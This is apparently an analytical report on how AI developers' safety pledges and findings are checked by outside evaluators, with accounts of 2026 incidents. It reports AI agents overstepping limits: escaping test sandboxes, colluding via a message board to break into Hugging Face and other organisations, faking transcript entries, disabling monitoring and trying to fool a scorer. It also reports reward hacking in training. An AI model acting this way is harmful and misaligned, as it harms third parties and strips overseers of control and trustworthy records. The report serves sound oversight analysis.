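Many companies promise outside testing only on conditions that they themselves judge. G42 would seek expert advice on its tests and safeguards "as deemed appropriate". OpenAI would have outsiders test its safeguards if it thought this necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available". Other companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" when they write about pausing development. A promise like this is almost impossible to break, because a company that skips the test can say the test wasn't appropriate.

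Such wording is defensible, because qualified assessors are scarce and a promise that a company can't keep is of little use. But a company could allow for the shortage and still be accountable by promising to explain publicly each time it goes without an outside test.

Some promises became weaker as they were revised. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it had dropped the commitment and said only that it "may" give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version in August left the thresholds out. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4.

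Google DeepMind made similar changes in the third version of its framework. It removed the number from a threshold it had set at a substantial acceleration of AI research, "e.g. 2x" the pace of 2020–2024. It replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to justify a release by how little risk the model added to what competitors had already released. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar clauses. If every company may match the weakest safeguards in the industry, one company weakening its own can lead the rest to follow.

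A company can also change what a promise to test before release covers, without rewriting the promise, by changing what it calls a release. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, September 2025) reported that civil society groups were concerned Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments through a new way of releasing models.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may revise a promise because it has learned that the original was bad. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly justified its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether this was the reason. The law may also encourage vague promises, such as those that say "may" instead of "will", because California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework.

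### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required the company to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. By May 2025, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor built a dangerous model without equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act.

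Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky gave the two main reasons. Kaplan pointed to competitors, and Karnofsky pointed to the pressure on staff to find models harmless. If Karnofsky is right, a company can be more honest about risk without a rigid rule.

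The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to restore its commitment. The institute's reviewers described a "moving goalpost" across the industry, since they thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges too. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. The institute was also unimpressed when Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed the option of a joint pause. Such a pause would require companies in several countries to stop at the same time on verifiable terms, and nobody had said what would trigger or end it, or who would decide.

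Karnofsky's argument seems the better of the two. It fits the general problem with incentives, and the company's critics should want its risk assessments to be honest. But it is at least as good a reason to take the decision away from the people who run the tests as it is to drop the pledge. The argument from competition is harder to assess, because it depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it, and every developer can believe this about itself. Anthropic also decides what counts as a significant lead. Still, it published its reasons at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do for their changes.

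A company may still pause after dropping a pledge. OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026, a month after the institute listed it among the companies retreating from their promises. But without a pledge, outsiders lose the ability to know in advance when a company will stop, and to object if it doesn't.

### Do these reviews reward paperwork?

One objection to scoring documents is that it rewards companies for writing them, and the index contains some good evidence for this. Between summer 2025 and summer 2026, the grades for safety frameworks rose from C to B− for Anthropic, from C to C+ for OpenAI, from D+ to C for Google DeepMind, and from D+ to C− for Meta. The institute accused these same four companies of weakening their pledges to pause. A change in the panel may explain part of the rise, but the companies had also published fuller frameworks, and more detail on other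 subjects can apparently outweigh the loss of the most important promise.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers from Stanford and other universities, scores what companies disclose about their models. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the latest edition, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Yet IBM is one of the companies that promised a safety framework at Seoul and never published a full one. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall doesn't show that the industry became much more secretive.

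Stelling and colleagues accept much of the objection. Under their criteria, a company earns credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high, and for hiring an auditor even if the auditor is incompetent. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. This case also supports their method, since people could accuse xAI of breaking a promise only because it had written one down. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If a company has never promised an internal audit, outsiders have nothing to hold it to, however good its private practice is.

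Comparing the document scores with tests of the models can help show whether companies with better documents also have better-behaved models. Gray Swan began publishing such tests in December 2026, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes. OpenAI and Anthropic, which lead the document reviews, took the top seven places for not cheating on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, against 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, while a model from Nvidia followed such instructions 94.3% of the time. With so few companies, the pattern could simply mean that those with the most money for safety both write better documents and train better-behaved models.

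## Outside checks of developers' own findings

Even a developer that publishes a great deal can be wrong. The most informative check is to compare its finding with an outsider's finding on the same question. Either one alone is hard to interpret, because the developer benefits from a reassuring answer and the outsider may have seen too little to judge. If the two agree, the developer's interests are less likely to explain the result, and if they disagree, readers can look for the reason.

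How much the second finding adds depends on how independent it is. In the earlier invented example, 10% of models were dangerous. A test that caught 80% of them, with false alarms on 5% of the safe ones, left a 2.3% chance that a model with a pass was dangerous. If an outsider runs a test of the same quality, and its errors have nothing to do with the developer's, a second pass lowers the chance to

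0.1 × 0.2² / (0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.95²) ≈ 0.5%

If the outsider only rereads the developer's results, the chance stays at 2.3%, no matter how distinguished the outsider is. Most real checks fall in between.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed example so far of a developer's finding and an outside check of it concerns how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research. This matters for safety because a company that improves its models faster has less time to test each one before using it to help build the next. Outsiders can't measure the effect well from public products, since most of the research happens inside the company.

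METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys, records of how much code people merged, and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to METR's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant data. Two of Anthropic's researchers met METR's team frequently, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR therefore knew far more than any reader of a system card, but much of its information came through the people whose work it was assessing.

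The main measurement is simple. Anthropic combines its models' benchmark scores into one index, its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (index points gained per year since October 2025) / (index points gained per year before)

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, by one measure, Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as it had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

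METR's figure for the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, one could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. A single jump is much less worrying than a lasting increase in speed, and outsiders needed Anthropic's data to tell which had happened.

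METR's overall judgement was less precise than the interval. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration closer to 1.3 or 3, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team. The estimate could be too high if Anthropic progressed unusually slowly in the earlier period. If its normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR used for comparison, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so the models may have improved less at work that requires judgement. But METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

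### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimated that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic had attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research, though it admitted that this was the evidence it was least able to support publicly.

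If the old pace counts as 1 and AI supplies 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI adds roughly 0.72 and everything else adds 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would be working at about 1.18 times its old pace, so AI would make it 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6 times, as fast as it would otherwise be.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

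The polls and the index could both be roughly right. Suppose that half of the time needed to improve a model is spent on people's work and half on waiting for computers to finish experiments. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the computers, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54 of what it was. The company then improves its models only about 1.8 times as fast.

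Four months earlier, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had tried to answer part of the question from public figures. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, his result was about individual researchers and did not show how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

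### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report on 14 August, two days after METR began its assessment. The report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and rated the risk from automated research as low. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), observed that this rating had not changed since the previous report, but that Anthropic held it with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic's models now scored too high on its best task-based tests for those tests to measure further improvement.

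The number two matters because it is a threshold for Anthropic. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens within its AI development. A reader of the public report would have concluded that the company had not yet reached this point.

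*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR worked through the private report's figures and found that one important indicator put the speed-up at 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

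METR had the stronger argument. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate of 1.97, which is below 2. But nobody can measure the speed of research to within 0.03, and the wording didn't tell readers how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall.

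METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its main report, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is severe. The practical disagreement is about whether the stronger security and monitoring were already due in July.

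In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and thought that the threshold appeared to have been crossed, judging by the report and Anthropic's policy. Whether it has been depends partly on what the pace of research is compared with. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes Anthropic's August claim as a comparison with the pace it would have without AI. METR's estimate of 1.9 is relative to Anthropic's own past pace. By the rough calculation above, 1.9 on METR's scale is about 1.6 on Anthropic's, which is below the threshold, but 2.8, the top of METR's interval, is about 2.1, which is above it. It therefore seems fairer to say that Anthropic has plausibly crossed the threshold than that it definitely has or hasn't.

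METR had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in May, when it reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February Risk Report (METR, 2026). It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR thought the survey Anthropic cited about the use of its model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. It also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR found that roughly this had happened. Anthropic's staff had told it that AI was mainly assisting researchers rather than making contributions on its own.

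### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing the removed information.

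As a result, readers can't check several of the most important claims. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, according to Rodriguez. It also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers can't see what changed METR's view or judge whether more information would have changed it again.

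thezvi suspects that the published figures are only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, and that the full case for acceleration is stronger. That may be true. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. Another qualified reader might have found the full case weaker.

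Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that an exact account of the causes would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but he was still weighing it.

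This argument is serious, because publishing instructions for faster AI research makes little sense if such research is dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was planning to sell shares to the public that month, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. One solution would be to show the full report confidentially to someone else, such as a second assessor or a government. thezvi supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena it.

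McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. An Anthropic estimate for October would be a better comparison with METR's than the August report is, because Anthropic finished two of the new models after the period the August report covers.

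Anthropic has been less restrictive with other reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was a lighter assessment for METR, based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with all four companies taking part. METR marked the few places where redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The heaviest redactions came with the deepest access, unsurprisingly, since assessors who see more have more to reveal. Giving assessors more access therefore doesn't automatically give the public more evidence.

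### Two tests of Astra

METR worked largely with Anthropic's own data. An outsider that designs its own test is more likely to find something the developer missed. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, designed its own test of GPT-6 Astra and published the results on 28 September.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through third-party software that the target relies on. The tests ran in a fully simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

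Astra appeared far better behaved than the older Sol in OpenAI's own tests, but in AISI's test it completed forbidden attacks more than four times as often as Sol. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The test with planted targets in Astra's system card had similar results.

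Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Sol. If AISI gave both models the same number of runs, the smallest number that could produce both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Even with that few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, if the runs were independent.

The tests probably measured different things. In OpenAI's test, Astra did well if it ignored the planted targets. AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. If both models had tried the attack in 35% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 83% of its tries and Sol in 18%, the figures would have been almost the same as AISI's, even though both models were equally willing to break the rules.

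AISI's result is therefore weak evidence that Astra was more *willing* than Sol to exceed its limits, but strong evidence that Astra's perfect score in OpenAI's test did not carry over to other situations, as OpenAI had warned. The number of completed attacks is also the more relevant measure for potential victims. But AISI's figure does not estimate how often the public version would do this, because that version has filters and most people give it ordinary work.

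OpenAI disclosed unfavourable results from outside tests in its system card but left them out of the launch announcement, as the security company Socket complained. In those tests, Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. Socket benefits when people worry about such attacks, but anyone can check its complaint by comparing the two documents.

Outside testers also make mistakes. AISI has disclosed that one of its own tests went beyond its permitted limits during an exercise that ran seven models on two simulated networks.

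### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests for made-up facts, while its own o3 and o4-mini models answered more and made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but judged o3 at least as well aligned as Claude overall.

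Each company published something unflattering about its own models. Competitors make good testers in some ways, because they have the necessary expertise and computing power and don't depend on the other company for contracts. They also have an obvious reason to find fault, and perhaps a reason to go easy if they expect to be tested in return. Both companies have long since replaced the models that were tested, so the exercise is now mainly of interest for its method.

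### Who gets checked

| Question | Developer's finding | Outsider's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose a serious risk of sabotage? | Very low risk, but not negligible | METR agreed |
| Did Anthropic's July 2026 models pose a catastrophic risk through automated research? | Low risk | METR agreed |
| Had those models reached the early-warning threshold? | Not yet, in public | METR found it plausible that they had |
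| Does GPT-6 Astra attack targets outside its assignment? | 0% in OpenAI's test | 29.2% in AISI's test |

The first row comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage here means harmful action that a model takes on its own and that contributes to a later catastrophe. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument.

In these pairs, METR and Anthropic agreed about the overall level of risk but disagreed about how close a threshold was. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because METR relied heavily on Anthropic's data and any errors in that data would have affected both assessments. The sharpest disagreement, about Astra, came from the outside evaluator that built its own test.

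Some errors are also almost impossible for an outsider to find from a company's documents. In August, Anthropic revealed that it had failed to notice a gap in its safety classifiers for eleven months. It then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Readers of its earlier reports could not have known about the gap, because Anthropic didn't know about it either.

Outside review can improve a developer's documents as well as test them. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6: the 11 February version and a revision it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision.

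All of these pairs come from a small and unrepresentative group. METR lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, 19 of them done in partnership with the developer, including its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen. Of the 19 partnerships, 18 involved only OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta appear only in the pilot study, and xAI does not appear at all, although it has given METR access to its models and free use of them.

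Developers usually decide whether to invite outside checks, and on what subject. Suppose they make 100 claims about safety, of which 30 are wrong, and they have some idea which ones are weak. If they invite outsiders to check half of the sound claims but only a tenth of the wrong ones, the outsiders will examine 38 claims and find three errors. The error rate will appear to be 8% when it is actually 30%. Anthropic's invitation to METR shows that a developer will sometimes allow outside checks on a subject where it has something to lose, but it doesn't show what an outsider would find at a company that has never invited one.

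## Incidents and stopped releases in 2026

Some failures become public because they do damage outside the company. A report on such an incident can establish that a failure is possible, how it came about and who noticed it, but not how often such failures happen.

Even a count of incidents is hard to interpret. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents in a year, notices 50 and publishes 25. A second developer has 40, notices 36 and publishes all 36. The second looks worse to outsiders, although it had fewer than half as many incidents.

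### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The best-known case became public on 16 July 2026 in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI system had spent a weekend breaking into its internal systems. Its AI-assisted monitoring had caught the intruder, but the company didn't know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to find out whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents.

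OpenAI had been running the hacking test ExploitGym with its usual cyber filters switched off. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to be isolated from one another. But they could install software through a shared internal service, which agents had been misusing since the spring. OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report on 26 August.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
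|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | A team noticed agents' messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network during ExploitGym | Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service, which they had controlled as administrators since 26 June | Staff took it offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
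| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice until after Hugging Face's announcement |

Agents got through the repaired service again less than two days after it came back. Staff had seen the agents' messages in May and June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the messages meant. It accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

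Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the shared service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and posted them for the others, which used the credentials along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get further in. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code in 41 places in Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts.

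These figures don't give a failure rate. The 700 agents that joined the attack were 58% of the 1,200 that used the message board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If it launched 30,000, about 2% joined. The agents also recruited one another, so they were not independent trials. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. A developer that tested each agent in complete isolation would not have seen this behaviour.

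OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, and that alarm was about agents taking over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, not about the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

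Two other accounts disagree about who discovered the activity. OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement on 21 July, credited its own security team. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says that by OpenAI's own account the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. Each account is partly right. OpenAI noticed the trouble in its own network six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, but connecting the two required information from both companies.

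During its investigation, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

### A broken test and a persistent model

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a piece of software by using one particular flaw. In some tasks this is impossible, because the flaw turns out not to be usable in that way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

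(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers were already using with more safeguards. One Sol agent reproduced an important step of the attack, so the danger was not confined to the prototype.

OpenAI first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that count as proof of a successful break-in. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for ways to fool it and hoped that records on Hugging Face would show how it worked. OpenAI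 had never switched that check on, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

The second explanation seems more plausible, because agents that already had the codes had less reason to steal solutions. It is also more troubling for anyone who relies on test results, because a general method for fooling the scorer would spoil every score, not only the score for one copied answer.

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it. Instead, it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the prototype. Some of that training took place while agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet, so a containment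 failure in the spring may have helped teach the behaviour that led to the one in July. The outside investigators did not examine the training, so this account comes only from OpenAI.

The incident shows that dangerous-capability tests can themselves create risk. To elicit a model's capabilities well, testers must remove safeguards, give the model tools and let it work for a long time, all of which make an accident more likely. OpenAI reports that its normal product instructions can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. That is reassuring for customers, but testers can't rely on protections they have deliberately removed. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims would do harm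 during training or internal tests.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but it is easier to catch an attack after studying it. Staff received an alert on 27 June but let the test continue, so the new 30-minute deadline for ruling out a false alarm may matter more than the better detectors. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

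### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit it gave them almost 1,200, selected by a broader search for agents that had used the message board. They say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra days, but they depended on its goodwill. A report written after the first two days would have relied on a small and selective sample. METR has estimated that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

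OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. They covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether the agents had collaborated or hidden anything. They did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. The investigators therefore had no mandate to judge the company's conduct. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the investigators' report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37. Readers depend almost entirely on OpenAI's report for information about the warning signs of May and June.

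The investigators also had limited access. They could not run the prototype, because OpenAI had locked it away from its own researchers too, and they had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators say that, except where they marked it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR's later assessment of Anthropic generally had deeper access but heavier redactions.

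Perhaps the most serious weakness was that three people had far too much material to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the Sol agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no case of Sol lying to them, but doubted they would have noticed.

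The transcripts were also not completely reliable. Agents had found a way to fake entries in them, and at least 96 transcripts contained fake entries. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but better fakes would have been harder to find.

The number of agents on the message board is fairly reliable because it comes mainly from a simple text search. Claims about what the agents were trying to achieve are less reliable because they depend much more on Sol's reading, and people checked only samples of it.

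The investigators disclosed their own incentives. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. They also worried that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators after an incident. They acknowledge that this concern affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Other escapes from testing

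After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July and that the tests involved dated back to April. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) says that a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malicious software in another, and nobody noticed at the time.

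OpenAI knew that its agents would test the barrier but overestimated its strength, while Anthropic believed there was a barrier when there wasn't one. Testers can avoid Anthropic's mistake without any advance in the science of evaluation, by checking whether an environment is connected to the internet before they put a model in it.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents if the companies had kept quiet. This is probably true of Anthropic's, but it is too strong for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. However, Hugging Face found the attack because it had good monitoring, and a smaller organisation might have missed it. Freedman and Hadfield also advocate for a bill in the US Congress that would create licensed outside verifiers.

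Other cases that year involved the Australian government's Medicare portal, and Meta and Google models in tests run through Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported in November that developers had often revealed such breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promises to err on the side of openness even when an incident's significance is unclear.

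AISI, like the companies, has lost control of a test. In its runs of 25 to 28 July, which used simulated networks, models took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, only days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. AISI has no model to sell, so commercial pressure can't fully explain containment failures. It is more likely to explain a slow response to an alarm than a hidden software flaw.

A different tester alone would therefore not have solved the problem. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls won't be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, explained in the earlier Axios article that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builder. Although today's models are not much smarter overall than OpenAI's security staff,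 they can try thousands of approaches at once, and the staff have to block all of them.

### Pauses and a shelved release

Developers also stopped work after incidents. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the prototype behind the attack and of models derived from it. In August it delayed other training, including its largest planned run. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

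OpenAI halted some of its work again in September. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. OpenAI ended that run, and by September 25 it had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. On either account, OpenAI gave up valuable work, and it said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

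These decisions count in the developers' favour, and they show that a company can stop even when competitors don't. But they all came after an incident, and testing is meant to give a company reason to stop before one. The escape on 20 September also happened after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its controls. OpenAI did disclose that escape more quickly, giving a public account within about five days. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's announcement came eight weeks after staff first noticed agents on the internet.

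OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that developers' own tests can work. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By December Gray Swan was publishing test results for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision delayed OpenAI's work but did not end it.

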